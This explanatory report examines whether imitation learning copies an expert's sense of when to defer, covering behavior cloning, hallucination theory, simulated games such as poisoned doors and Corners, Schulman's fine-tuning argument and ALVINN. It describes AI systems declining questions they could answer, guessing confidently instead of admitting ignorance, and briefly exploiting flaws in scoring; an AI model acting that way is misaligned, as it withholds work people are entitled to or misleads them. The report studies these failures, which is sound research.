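# Does imitating an expert's answers also copy the expert's sense of when to defer?

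## Expert, imitator and the decision to defer

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task from records of someone else performing it. It suits tasks that are easier to show than to describe. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots and other machines, gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup. The simplest form of imitation learning is behavior cloning. An expert, which may be a person or another system, responds to many inputs, and supervised learning adjusts an imitator until it gives the same responses to those inputs. The inputs might be camera images and the responses steering movements, or they might be questions and written answers. Behavior cloning is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT) when the imitator is a language model that has already learned from a large body of text. If the expert is itself a model, researchers usually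 call the expert the teacher, the imitator the student, and the process distillation.

Experts sometimes defer instead of answering. A family doctor refers some patients to a specialist, and a driver in thick fog pulls over. Deferral here means any act that hands a decision back, whether by asking, stopping, referring someone elsewhere or declining to answer. Abstention means declining to answer. The plainest example is "I don't know", but *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of how language models handle unanswerable questions, also counts replies that point out a fault in the question. It does not count replies that take the question as written and add no caveat.

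A good expert defers near their competence limit, the line between the inputs they handle reliably and the rest. An imitator's competence limit usually lies somewhere else. The imitator might therefore copy how often the expert defers (the deferral rate) or which inputs the expert defers on (the deferral pattern) without learning to defer on the inputs it can't handle itself, which is the skill that made the expert's deferrals useful.

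### One hundred questions

An expert and its imitator can differ widely in what they know, where a system knows an answer if it reliably gives the right one. For example, out of 100 questions, the expert might know 90 and say "I don't know" to the other 10, while the imitator knows 50 and guesses wrong on the other 50.

If the imitator copies only how often the expert defers, and abstains on 10 questions at random, it answers the other 90 and gets 45 right on average. If it also copies which questions the expert defers on, the result depends on whether it could have answered those 10 itself. If it couldn't have answered any of them, as might happen if the expert's hard questions are hard for everyone, it answers 90 and gets 50 right. If it could have answered all of them, because it happens to be strong exactly where the expert is weak, it gets only 40 right, which is worse than abstaining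 at random. An imitator that defers on the questions it can't answer itself answers 50 and gets them all right.

| What the imitator does | Answers given | Right | Wrong | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the rate, at random | 90 | 45 | 45 | 0 |
| Copies the pattern; expert's 10 outside its own 50 | 90 | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Copies the pattern; expert's 10 inside its own 50 | 90 | 40 | 50 | −10 |
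| Defers at its own limit | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 |

A test that counts only right answers gives the second row and the last row the same score, 50. The second row's 40 wrong answers affect the score only if errors are penalized. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a penalty. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold stated in the question. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected score from answering is p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t), which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.5 a wrong answer loses one point, which gives the scores in the last column. At t = 0.9 it loses nine, so the imitator in the second row scores −310, while the one in the last row still scores 50.

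Deferral also depends on calibration, the agreement between a system's confidence in its answers and how often those answers are right. The usual illustration, which Kalai and colleagues take from the statistician Philip Dawid, is a weather forecaster. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 30 percent chance of rain, it rains about 30 percent of the time, and the same holds for every other figure the forecaster uses. A language model's confidence can mean the probabilities it computes for its possible answers or its verbalized confidence, which it states in words or numbers as part of the answer, and the two may differ.

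Expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes calibration in one number, with zero being perfect. To compute it, one groups answers by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by its group's share of all answers. Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 90 percent confidence and gets 45 right (75 percent), and gives 40 answers at 60 percent confidence and gets 24 right (60 percent). The gaps are 0.15 and 0, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

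A low ECE is not enough for a system to defer well. In a town where it rains on 30 percent of days, a forecaster who predicts a 30 percent chance of rain every morning has an ECE of zero, but the forecasts do not help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Similarly, the imitator in the table's second row could assign 56 percent confidence to each of its 90 answers and be almost perfectly calibrated, but those scores would not separate the 50 right answers from the 40 wrong ones.

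### What a clone learns from an expert who knows more

A short probability argument gives reason to expect trouble. The expert and the imitator both receive an input x, and each gives a response a. The expert also has hidden information h, which is whatever the expert knows or sees when acting that the imitator does not. The expert gives each response with probability P(a | x, h), which depends on both x and h. The imitator has only x, so it gives each response with some probability q(a | x).

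Behavior cloning, as *Physical AI* defines it for systems that output probabilities, minimizes the negative log-likelihood of the expert's responses. That is the average of −log q(a | x) over the recorded pairs, so the imitator pays a large penalty whenever it gave low probability to what the expert actually did. For any given x, this average is smallest when q matches the frequencies with which the expert gives each response to x. The perfect clone therefore has q(a | x) = P(a | x), and the ordinary rules of probability expand the right-hand side:

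P(a | x) = Σₕ P(a | x, h) · P(h | x)

The sum runs over every possible value of the hidden information, h. We get exactly the same distribution of responses by drawing a value of h at random, according to its probability given x, and then responding as the expert would have on seeing that value. A perfect clone therefore behaves as if it had guessed the missing information and then treated its guess as an observation.

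Several groups have reached this result by different routes. In *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) proved that a simulated student's best imitation is the average of the teacher's behavior over all the situations that look alike to the student. They called this policy averaging. They used "imitation gap" for the difference between the teacher's and student's policies, but in this report the term means the resulting loss in performance. That loss is severe in the poisoned doors game they built to show the problem. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) derives the same kind of average for an expert who follows a fixed rule.

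*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives the simplest worked example. A prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and the other box contains a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. The imitator learns from the expert's choices but never sees where the prize is, so it picks each box with probability one half and wins half the time.

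If the game also lets players ask where the prize is, the expert has no use for that option, so P(ask | h) is zero for both values of h. The average over h is also zero, so the clone never asks, even though, unlike the expert, it needs to. In general, replacing a with "defer" shows that the clone's chance of deferring on x is the expert's chance of deferring on x, averaged over the hidden information. Over all inputs, the clone therefore defers at the same rate as the expert. This rate does not depend on whether the clone's own answers are right.

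An imitator can copy the expert's pattern of deferral only as far as the input x reveals it. For example, a doctor might refer one patient in ten because of something she notices in the examination room, while the imitator works from written notes that leave it out. Among patients whose notes look alike, a perfect imitator refers one in ten at random. It matches the doctor's referral rate but not her choice of patients, like the imitator in the first row of the table.

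After the clone guesses, it can also mistake its own guess for evidence. Ortega and colleagues examined what the model predicts after it opens a box in the prize game. In the training records, whoever opened box 1 knew that the prize was there. A model that treats its own choice like the choices in those records becomes certain that its box holds the prize, although the correct probability is still one half. They called this self-delusion. Their remedy is to treat the model's own past actions as interventions, which provide no evidence about what the expert knew.

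They applied the same reasoning to language models, where the hidden variable is anything about the writer that the text does not show, such as intention. Each word the model produces becomes part of the context for the next. If the first word is one that only an informed writer would have chosen, the rest of an informed answer becomes more likely, whether or not the model has the information to complete it.

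The size of the effect depends on x, and Ortega and colleagues noted that it becomes small when the observations already reveal most of the hidden variable. More data of the same kind does not help, and neither does a larger model, because the formula describes a clone that has already learned perfectly. A clone can also fail because of distribution shift, a mismatch between the inputs in training and those in use, and *Physical AI* warns that a low imitation error does not guarantee success in operation. Unlike the first problem, distribution shift can be fixed with demonstrations that cover the missing situations.

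### Asking too rarely and too often

The AI researcher Leo Gao applied this to deferral in 2021. Suppose a human demonstrator has more common sense than the model. The human seldom needs to ask about everyday matters, so the demonstrations contain few such questions, and the clone asks just as seldom. But it still has to reproduce actions that depended on facts the human learned long before the recording. By the formula above, the clone guesses the facts it lacks and acts as confidently as if it knew them. Gao regarded this as a safety problem, since people want a system to seek missing information rather than invent it.

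If the model instead knows more than the human, the human's responses do not depend on the extra knowledge, so the best prediction of them ignores it. The model therefore asks a question it could have answered itself, then makes a decision no better than the human's. Gao thought this less dangerous but still harmful, because it wastes effort and can lead people to underestimate the model's abilities. The same model can have both faults in different subjects.

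The problem remains even when expert and imitator have exactly the same inputs, as Gao's calculator example shows. A person and a model face the same arithmetic problems, and each may use a calculator for a small penalty. The person multiplies two-digit numbers mentally and uses the calculator for longer ones. If a model trained on this record is worse at mental arithmetic, it will write down two-digit products without the calculator and get some of them wrong. If it is better, it will use the calculator when it doesn't need to. Both can see the numbers that determine the product, but they differ in their ability to work it out, and for an imitator that can't, the product plays the role of h.

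The obvious fix is to put everything the expert knows into x, but Gao considered this impractical because so much of what people rely on is implicit. Gao added that if the designers forget an item, the model gives no sign that anything is missing. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025), a paper on robotic manipulation and video games, instead limits what the expert sees during the demonstrations. An expert who lacks the information has to search for it, so the demonstrations include the search. That can work where the experimenter controls what the demonstrator sees, but an experimenter can't hide what a person has already learned from their education.

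### What the training loss rewards

The usual training loss, −log q, penalizes overconfidence because it grows without limit as q, the probability the model gives the recorded response, approaches zero. A model that puts all its probability on one response therefore incurs a very large loss whenever the record holds another. This pushes the model toward calibration, but only about what the expert will say.

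Kalai and colleagues made the point precisely for language models in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. They considered all the responses to which the model gives more than some threshold probability, and compared how often the model produces one of them with how often the training text contains one. If the two frequencies differ, raising or lowering all those probabilities by a common factor would reduce the loss, so the frequencies match in a model that has reached a minimum. Both frequencies concern what appears in the text, not how often the model is right about a fact it failed to learn.

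They also proved that a model can make errors even when it imitates a source that is never wrong. In their setup, each question has one correct answer that follows no pattern, as with birthdays, and the source either gives that answer or says "I don't know". If a model learns from a finite sample of this source and stays calibrated to it, its error rate is at least the share of training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once, apart from small correction terms. For example, if 20 percent of birthday facts occur only once in the training text, a pretrained model should get at least 20 percent of birthday facts wrong.

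Suppose, for example, that a source asked for people's birthdays gives a date for seven people in ten and says "I don't know" for the rest. A model that matches the source abstains just as often, so when asked about someone whose birthday it never encountered, it still has to put about 70 percent of its probability on dates, and 364 of the 365 dates are wrong. Kalai and colleagues pointed out that a system can easily avoid all such errors, for instance by looking questions up in a fixed database and replying "I don't know" to anything else. But that system matches the training text badly, and the standard loss would penalize it.

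An imitator could still learn to defer at its own limit. If the same questions are hard for both it and the expert, a rule such as "abstain when no answer stands out" would reproduce many of the expert's abstentions, so training might produce that rule. But the loss does not reward following it on questions where the expert's and imitator's limits differ.

### The people who did not answer

So far the expert's "I don't know" has been part of the record. Often it is not. A thousand people may read a question on a public forum; the 20 who know the answer reply, and the other 980 read on. The text that remains is 20 confident answers. A model trained on it learns the distribution of responses among those who responded:

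P(a | x, someone replied) = P(a | x) / (1 − P(silence | x))

The division removes silence and scales up the probabilities of the other reactions. Deferral was the most common reaction among the readers, but its probability in the data is nearly zero. Something similar happens when a company pays people to write model answers and they skip the questions they cannot handle. If the expert's 10 abstentions in the earlier example are missing from the record, the imitator has no abstentions to copy, so it answers all 100 questions and gets 50 wrong.

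*Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) reports a result that fits this account. It tested small language models that had no later training from human feedback, including the English GPT-2 and Japanese models from the company rinna. GPT-2 answered 10 questions on topics within the training data and 20 on topics outside it, 30 times each. Phrases such as "not sure" or "perhaps" appeared in roughly 4 percent of answers to both kinds of question. None of the models hedged significantly more on unfamiliar topics, although the probabilities they computed were lower for unfamiliar prompts. Training on Wikipedia, where hedging is rare, produced almost no expressions of doubt.

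The experiment used small models and short lists of questions, and much larger models with further training may behave differently. It also doesn't show why the training text contains so little hedging. Two plausible causes are that people who don't know an answer don't write one, and that an encyclopedia's house style discourages hedging.

### Schulman's argument about language models

When OpenAI (2022) released ChatGPT, it gave reasons why false but plausible answers were hard to eliminate. One was that supervised training can mislead a model, because the best reply depends on the model's own knowledge but the examples reflect a human demonstrator's. The demonstrators were trainers who wrote both the user's and the assistant's sides of sample conversations, with suggestions from a model. Another reason was that training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer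 correctly. OpenAI also acknowledged that the model usually guessed what a user meant by an ambiguous request, when ideally it would have asked.

John Schulman, a cofounder of OpenAI and the lead developer of ChatGPT, expanded on the point in a public lecture at Berkeley on April 19, 2023, which Berkeley News covered in *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*. As The Decoder, a news site about AI, summarized the lecture, Schulman pictured a pretrained model as containing a kind of knowledge graph, a web of facts from its training text. Fine-tuning teaches the model a function that turns this graph into answers. If the fine-tuning examples include a question about the genre of Star Wars, with the answer "sci-fi", and that fact is already in the graph, the model learns to report what it knows. If they include a question about the title of the spin-off film about Han Solo,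 and the answer "Solo" is not in the graph, the model learns to make up a title, even though the answer in the example is correct. The people who write the examples cannot prevent this by being careful, because they do not know which facts the model holds.

According to Schulman, cloning examples in which the assistant voices uncertainty, challenges a premise or admits a mistake can teach a model to produce such replies, but not when to use them. To teach that, he looked to reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own answers and receives a score for each, so the training signal depends on how the model itself performed. He thought this feasible at least for simple questions, where models seem able to estimate whether they know the answer. Gao had made a similar case, with the reservation that a model may learn to exploit flaws in the scoring.

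Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, restated the argument and limited it to questions that a model must answer from its own knowledge, excluding requests to summarize a supplied text or write a story. Goldberg allowed that a model may memorize an unfamiliar fact from the examples without harm. The harm comes when the model generalizes from them, which is the purpose of the training. Goldberg expected a student model trained on a teacher model's answers to invent answers to questions that only the teacher could answer, and to abstain on questions that it could have answered but the teacher could not.

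Readers of Goldberg's essay raised two objections. The first was that Schulman's picture assumes fine-tuning leaves the knowledge graph unchanged, but in practice fine-tuning often changes all of a model's weights, so training on "Solo" may teach the model the fact itself. The second was that in OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, a sibling of ChatGPT, the models with supervised fine-tuning hallucinated less than both the base models and those also trained with reinforcement learning. Another reader replied that the advantage over reinforcement learning was small and held only for the largest model.

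The InstructGPT comparison is evidence against the claim that supervised fine-tuning always makes hallucination worse. It is weaker evidence against Schulman's argument, which depends on whether the model had already learned each fact in its fine-tuning examples, because an overall hallucination rate does not separate the facts it had learned from those it had not. Fine-tuning experiments that separate these two groups of facts test his argument more directly.

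## Agents that copy a guide who can see more than they can

It is hard to find out which facts a language model lacks. In a simulated game, experimenters control what the teacher can see that the student cannot. Every outcome also has a score, so they can measure how much copying a better-informed teacher lowers the student's score.

### The poisoned doors

In the poisoned doors game, designed by Weihs and colleagues, a player chooses one of four doors. The first has a lock with a ten-digit code that stays the same from game to game. Entering the right code earns 1 point, and a wrong code earns nothing. The other three doors are unlocked. One of them, chosen at random before each game, gives the player 2 points, and each of the other two takes away 2 points. The teacher knows which door gives 2 points and opens it immediately. The student can't tell the three unlocked doors apart.

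A perfect clone therefore opens each unlocked door with probability one third. Its expected score is

(1/3) × 2 + (2/3) × (−2) = −2/3.

A student that always opened the locked door with the right code would score 1. Opening this door is like deferring, because the student gives up the chance to win 2 points but avoids the risk of losing 2. The teacher never needs this door, so the clone never chooses it. On average the teacher outscores the clone by 2.67 points. One point of that gap comes from not knowing where the prize is, which no student can avoid. The other 1.67 points come from copying a teacher who does know. The clone does worse as the number of doors grows. With N doors in all, its expected score is −2(N − 3)/(N − 1), which approaches −2, while the locked door still gives 1.

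*Active Feature Acquisition by Distilling an Oracle Teacher* (2026) addresses a related problem in which a system chooses what to measure next and learns from a teacher that can see the outcome in advance. The highest rate at which the student can agree with such a teacher depends only on how ambiguous the student's view is. In the poisoned doors game, that rate is one in three. Agreement is also the wrong goal in this game, because a student that always opens the locked door never matches the teacher's choice but still beats the clone.

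When Weihs and colleagues ran the experiment, students that learned by imitation scored −0.59, slightly better than −0.67, probably because the figure is the expected best of ten training runs. Students that learned from reward alone scored 0, which is what a player gets for choosing the lock and entering a wrong code. Each digit can be 0, 1 or 2, which gives 59,049 possible codes, so trial and error rarely finds the right one. Standard combinations of imitation and reward reached −0.17. If imitation comes first, the student starts the reward stage with a habit of never trying the lock.

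### How ADVISOR decides when to stop imitating

Weihs and colleagues' own method, ADVISOR (from "Adaptive Insubordination"), also uses both the teacher and the reward, but it sets the balance separately for each situation. The student's network gets a second output, called the auxiliary actor, which learns only by imitation and sees only what the student sees. It therefore estimates what a pure clone would do. At every step, ADVISOR measures the distance d between the teacher's choice and the auxiliary actor's probabilities. If the teacher always picks a single action, d is −log of the probability that the auxiliary actor gave to that action. The distance then sets a weight,

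w = e^(−αd),

where α is a constant that the designer picks. The student's training loss is w times the imitation loss plus (1 − w) times the reward loss.

In the poisoned doors game, the auxiliary actor can at best give the teacher's door a probability of one third, so d is log 3, or about 1.1. With α = 4, the smallest value in the experiment, w is 1/81, so the student learns which door to choose almost entirely from reward. The code, however, never changes, so the student can memorize it. The teacher can answer at any point in the game, and presumably supplies the digits once the student has chosen the lock. When the auxiliary actor gives each correct digit a probability of 99 percent, w is about 0.96 and the student copies the teacher. ADVISOR scored 1, the best possible result for a player who can't see the prize.

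Other tasks gave the student a way to get the information it lacked. The student had to cross a grid full of lava, where one wrong step ends the game, or full of walls, which only waste time. In some versions the grid was dark until the student pressed a light switch, which is its equivalent of asking a question. The teacher knew the whole map and took the shortest path whether or not the light was on, so it never pressed the switch.

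| Task | Imitation only | Reward only | Standard combinations | ADVISOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned doors | −0.59 | 0 | −0.17 | 1 |
| Lava, light always on | 0.88 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Lava, switch works for good | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Lava, switch works for one step | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.77 |
| Walls, light always on | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Walls, switch works for good | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
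| Walls, switch works for one step | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

Imitation alone nearly solved the lava task with the light on but failed completely in the dark, even though the dark grids were smaller. ADVISOR succeeded in the dark because its auxiliary actor can't predict the teacher's moves from a blank picture. This lowers w, the weight on imitation, so the student can learn from reward that using the switch helps.

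The advantage was smaller in realistic 3D buildings. When the student had to reach a given position, ADVISOR succeeded 88 percent of the time, against 77 percent for imitation and 79 percent for reward alone. When the student had to find a given kind of object, ADVISOR succeeded 30 percent of the time and imitation 14 percent, but reward alone did slightly better, at 32 percent.

ADVISOR needs a reward signal, which recorded demonstrations do not contain. Its weight also measures only whether the student can predict the teacher's action, not whether the action suits the student. If a steadier teacher always takes the narrow bridge, the student can predict that choice perfectly, so ADVISOR will train even a clumsier student to copy it.

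### Looking around is never demonstrated

Weihs and colleagues also varied how much more the teacher could see. In their lighthouse game, the goal lay in one corner of a grid and each player saw only the squares within a fixed distance. Students learned nearly optimal behavior from a teacher with the same range of vision, but did much worse when the teacher saw only a little farther. But the largest differences in vision did not always produce the worst students.

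The problem persists with recent methods. In *RAIL*, Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026) used a game called Corners, in which a player starts at the center of a 9-by-9 grid and has 60 moves to reach one particular corner. Only the teacher sees which corner it is. Visiting all four takes 28 moves, so a student can always win by trying each one. Students that learned from reward alone won every time. Students that copied the teacher won 24 percent of the time, about as often as a player who picks one corner at random and never tries another. In a second game, TunnelVision, the teacher sees all the neighboring squares but the student sees only the three in front of it, so the student has to turn to look for obstacles, which the teacher has no reason to do. Students that copied the teacher succeeded 12 percent of the time, while those that learned from reward again succeeded every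 time.

Distribution shift explains only a little of this. Mammadov and colleagues also tried DAgger, in which the student plays and the teacher labels each situation the student reaches with the action the teacher would take. DAgger students still won only 38 percent of Corners games and 15 percent of TunnelVision games. When the students had the teacher's view, every imitation method matched or came close to the teacher, so the missing information was the main cause.

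Their solution, RAIL, trains the teacher to act only on information the student can also see. Students then won every game of both kinds. As a check, the researchers tried to read the target corner from the teacher's internal representation and got it right 25.4 percent of the time, which is close to chance. The method works when the teacher is a program still in training, but nobody can retrain a human expert this way.

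*A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) considers a harder case, with a fixed expert and no reward signal. A tiger waits behind one of two doors and gold lies behind the other. A player gains 10 points for finding the gold and loses 100 for meeting the tiger. The player can first listen at the doors, which loses 1 point and, in the simplest version, reveals where the tiger is. The expert already knows where the tiger is, so it never listens. If we ignore the discount on later rewards, a clone that opens a door at random scores −45 points on average, while a player who listens first scores 9.

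The demonstrations don't show the penalty for listening, so Vuorio and colleagues concluded that nobody could solve the problem without assuming one. Their method infers the expert's goals from the demonstrations, and the designer adds an estimate of the penalty. When they set the penalty low, the agent listened more and found the gold more often, but at the lowest settings it listened forever and never opened a door. As they raised the penalty, it listened less and gambled more. The agent's deferral rate thus depended on the designer's estimate, which the expert's behavior could not supply.

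### A student that treats its own choices as evidence

The prize game in the previous section, in which a clone treated its own guess as evidence, ended after one choice. Ortega and colleagues also examined a game with many rounds, where the same mistake affects later choices. The game has five slot machines. One pays out 75 percent of the time and each of the others 25 percent. The expert knows which machine is best but chooses it only 60 percent of the time, and each of the others 10 percent.

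Suppose a student that has learned to predict this expert starts by choosing machine 3 at random, and the machine doesn't pay. If the student treats the choice as though the expert had made it, then for each machine that could be the best, it multiplies the probability that the expert would choose machine 3 by the probability that machine 3 wouldn't pay. This gives 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 if machine 3 is the best, and 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075 for each of the other four. The student's probability that machine 3 is the best therefore rises from 20 percent to 0.15/(0.15 + 4 × 0.075), or 33 percent, even though the machine didn't pay.

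The mistake carries over to the second round. The student chooses machine 3 again with probability (1/3) × 0.6 + (2/3) × 0.1, or 27 percent, up from 20 percent. Choosing a machine multiplies its odds against any other machine by six, and a failure only divides them by three, so the student becomes more confident in the machine even when it fails. A success would have raised the student's confidence even more.

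Ortega and colleagues simulated three students of this kind for 20 rounds each, with machine 1 as the best. One played machine 3 in 19 rounds and collected five payouts. Another settled on machine 2, and only the third found machine 1.

Their remedy is to treat the student's own choices as interventions. In this game, that means leaving out the factors 0.6 and 0.1, because the hidden information did not cause those choices. The student then learns only from the result. The probability that machine 3 is the best falls to 0.25/(0.25 + 4 × 0.75), or 8 percent, and the chance of choosing it again falls to 14 percent. All three simulated students that used this rule ended up choosing machine 1.

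A neural network has no separate factor to delete, so the correction has to come through training. In what Ortega and colleagues call counterfactual teaching, the student plays, and at each step an expert who knows the hidden information shows what they would have done. The student's loss depends on the probability it gave to the expert's action, but the game continues from the student's own action. Recorded demonstrations can't replace the expert because they don't show what would have happened after the student departs from them. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022) proposes a way to use recordings when the student can also practice in the environment. The student first explores without knowing the hidden information and learns to infer it from the results. Because the student doesn't know this information when it acts, its actions carry no false evidence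 about it. The student then applies the same inference to the expert's recordings to learn what the expert does in each case.

### When a long history makes up for a poor view

A student may be able to learn the missing information over time. In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) proved that a student with access to its full history can eventually perform as well as the expert on average, under two main conditions. The history must eventually reveal the hidden information, and the student must be able to recover from early mistakes. The guarantee covers on-policy methods such as DAgger, which train the student on situations that its own actions produce, but not behavior cloning.

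They tested this on a version of the slot-machine game with 2,000 rounds. The on-policy student matched the expert wherever the feedback carried any information. The clone had the same history, but in many settings it chose a machine at random and kept choosing it, so it was right one time in five. Small changes in how often the expert or the feedback was wrong could move the clone from success to complete failure. The clone succeeded over a wider range of feedback noise when the expert was more careless. The calculation above suggests this is because a careless expert's choices are weaker evidence, so the clone infers less from its own choices.

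More history can even hurt performance. In one of their simulated running tasks, the expert knew the target speed and the student saw only whether it was currently too fast or too slow. Giving clones the last five steps made them do worse, because they tended to repeat their previous action. DAgger students did not decline as sharply.

These results show that a student can sometimes make up for hidden information, but they are less useful for deferral. The guarantee concerns average performance as an episode grows ever longer, so the effect of early mistakes shrinks toward zero. Deferral is most useful when the first mistake does serious harm or cannot be undone. A player who opens the tiger's door has no later rounds in which to recover, and a collision in TunnelVision ends the game. Even a student that draws correct inferences from its history also chooses only among actions the expert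 would take. In the tiger game, the expert never listens, wherever the tiger is, so this student never listens either.

### Good plans that a weaker player would spoil

A model can also be too cautious if it learned from players less capable than itself. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) studies models that learn to predict many players, good and bad, and then act by predicting what a player who goes on to win would do. The paper calls the resulting error predictor-policy incoherence.

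Their example is a game of three rounds in which the player picks a diamond or a heart each time. Three diamonds always win, and any other sequence that starts with a diamond loses. Starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever the player picks next. Suppose the model learns from players who choose at random. Only a quarter of those who start with a diamond go on to pick two more, while half of those who start with a heart win, so one third of the winners started with a diamond and two thirds with a heart. A model that imitates the winners starts with a heart two thirds of the time and wins two games in three overall. It would win every game if it always started with a diamond, because every winner it learned from who started that way picked diamonds in the next two rounds, and it would do the same. It usually starts with a heart instead because most players in its data who started with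 a diamond didn't go on to pick two more.

In this case the model behaves like the doctor who refers a patient they could have treated. More data from the same players doesn't help, but retraining the model on its own winning games does. In the card game, each round of retraining doubles the odds of starting with a diamond, from 1:2 to 1:1 and then 2:1. Douglas and colleagues proved that repeated retraining leads to optimal play in games of this kind, provided the model initially gives every action some probability. They also tested retraining on tic-tac-toe, using a small model that had learned from every possible game. Counting a win as 1 and a draw as one half, the model's average score when moving first against a random opponent rose from 0.71 to 0.83 after two rounds.

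Retraining a model on its own attempts also corrects it when it treats its choices as evidence. Douglas and colleagues trained a model on experts opening a padlock with 15 switches. The experts knew the full combination, but the model couldn't see five of the settings, which changed from game to game. It learned to predict that the lock would open after it set those switches, as it always had for the experts. The researchers then fine-tuned it on its own attempts, with the failures labeled. Its predictions became much more accurate, with the distance between its predicted and actual chances of success falling from 1.39 to 0.18, but it opened the lock only slightly more often (17.1 percent of the time, up from 16.3 percent).

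## Cars and robots cloned from human driving and handling

A driver and a camera on the same vehicle see roughly the same road, so hidden information matters less here than in the simulated games. But good drivers rarely get into trouble, so recordings of their driving contain little about how to recover from it and almost nothing about when to hand over control.

### ALVINN and the unfamiliar road

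ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) was an early system that learned to drive by copying a person. Dean Pomerleau built it at Carnegie Mellon University around 1990 to steer the Navlab, a converted Chevrolet van. *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a very small network, in which a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels fed five hidden units, which fed 30 output units for steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. A person drove for about five minutes at 4 miles per hour while the network learned to produce output that peaked at the person's steering direction and fell off smoothly on either side. The network could then follow parts of the road it had not been trained on, at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed.

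Pomerleau foresaw two problems with training a network on a person's driving. Because the driver kept to the middle of the road, the training data would never include the view from the edge or the steering needed to get back. A long straight stretch would also supply so many nearly identical images that the network would lose its ability to take curves.

Software supplied the missing recoveries by shifting each image seven times to the left and seven times to the right, in steps of a quarter of a meter, which gave 14 extra views as if the van had strayed from the center. The driver had never been in those positions, so the software also had to work out the right steering for each. *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (1992), Pomerleau's doctoral thesis, gives the rule as steering toward the point that the driver's own course would reach in two or three seconds. To avoid training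 on repetitive images, the system kept a buffer of 200 varied ones and trained on all of them in each round.

The thesis compared three networks on 100 meters of bicycle path. The one trained only on the raw images soon drove off the right side. Pomerleau attributed this to the network overlearning the right turn at the end of the training run, so the failure doesn't show how much the missing recoveries mattered. A network also trained on the shifted images stayed on the path but ran 28.9 centimeters right of center on average. Adding the buffer reduced that average to 2.7 centimeters. All three networks trained on the same number of images, so the improvement came from the range of situations in them.

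ALVINN still needed a way to recognize a road it couldn't handle. Pomerleau first looked at the shape of the steering output. On a familiar road, the network produced a single hill. At a fork it produced two peaks, and a network trained on one-lane roads produced a flat-topped hill when the road widened to two lanes. Pomerleau measured how far each output was from the nearest ideal hill. Over trials on several types of road, this distance had an average correlation of 0.82 with the steering error. A clone's output can therefore contain a useful sign that it has reached the limit of its competence, even though nobody demonstrated that sign.

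But the network's output did not always show that a road was unusual. Pomerleau trained a network on artificial pictures of roads with unbroken lines, then showed it a picture with a long piece of the right-hand line missing. The hill of activity across its steering outputs was slightly better formed than on a normal picture. Steering straight ahead was a sensible response, but on a real road the gap might have been an exit ramp.

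Pomerleau therefore estimated reliability separately. In *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation*, he gave the network a second task, redrawing the camera image on extra outputs. Everything had to pass through the few hidden units, so the network learned to encode only what was common in training, such as road edges and lane markers. As a result, it redrew familiar roads well and unfamiliar ones badly. The reconstruction error is 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the real and redrawn images. On a quarter-mile stretch that began as a single lane and became a two-lane street, the reconstruction error and the steering error had a correlation of 0.92.

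The van slowed when the reconstruction error rose. The system could also run several networks at once, each trained on one type of road, and steer with whichever had the lowest error. A high error from every network would be a warning that none suited the road.

This estimate compares the current image with what the network learned to encode, so it depends on the imitator's own training rather than the driver's judgment, as a useful deferral rule should. But it measures how familiar the image is, which is only a proxy for whether the network can steer correctly. An earlier version, which ran the network backward to redraw the image, gave a high error on a left turn sharper than most in training, although the network steered it correctly. Pomerleau also attributed the method's success to the small number of hidden units and the narrow range of training roads. A network large enough to redraw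 any image would have a low error even on unfamiliar roads, so the method would give no warning.

### How small errors grow

ALVINN needed practice at recovering because a vehicle's mistakes change what it sees next. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, describes the same loop in robots, whose actions influence their next observations and therefore their next actions. If a clone drifts slightly to the right, it sees a view that is slightly rarer in the recordings, steers a little worse, and drifts farther. Researchers call this compounding error.

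Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out in 2010 how much damage it can do. Suppose a task has T steps and the clone makes a mistake with probability ε at each step, as long as it remains in situations the expert would reach. After its first mistake, the demonstrations may no longer cover where it is, so in the worst case it loses one point on every remaining step. A first mistake at step 1 spoils T steps, one at step 2 spoils T − 1 steps, and so on. The expected loss is therefore at most

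ε · (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε · T(T + 1)/2,

which grows with the square of the task's length. With one mistake in a thousand steps, a 100-step task can lose about 5 points and a 200-step task about 20.

Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell introduced DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", in 2011 to challenge the assumption that the clone cannot recover after its first mistake. As in the Corners game, the expert labels the situations that the clone itself reaches. The designers add these labels to all the earlier data, retrain the clone, and repeat the process. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a DAgger student stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds, while additional ordinary demonstrations did little to improve a clone.

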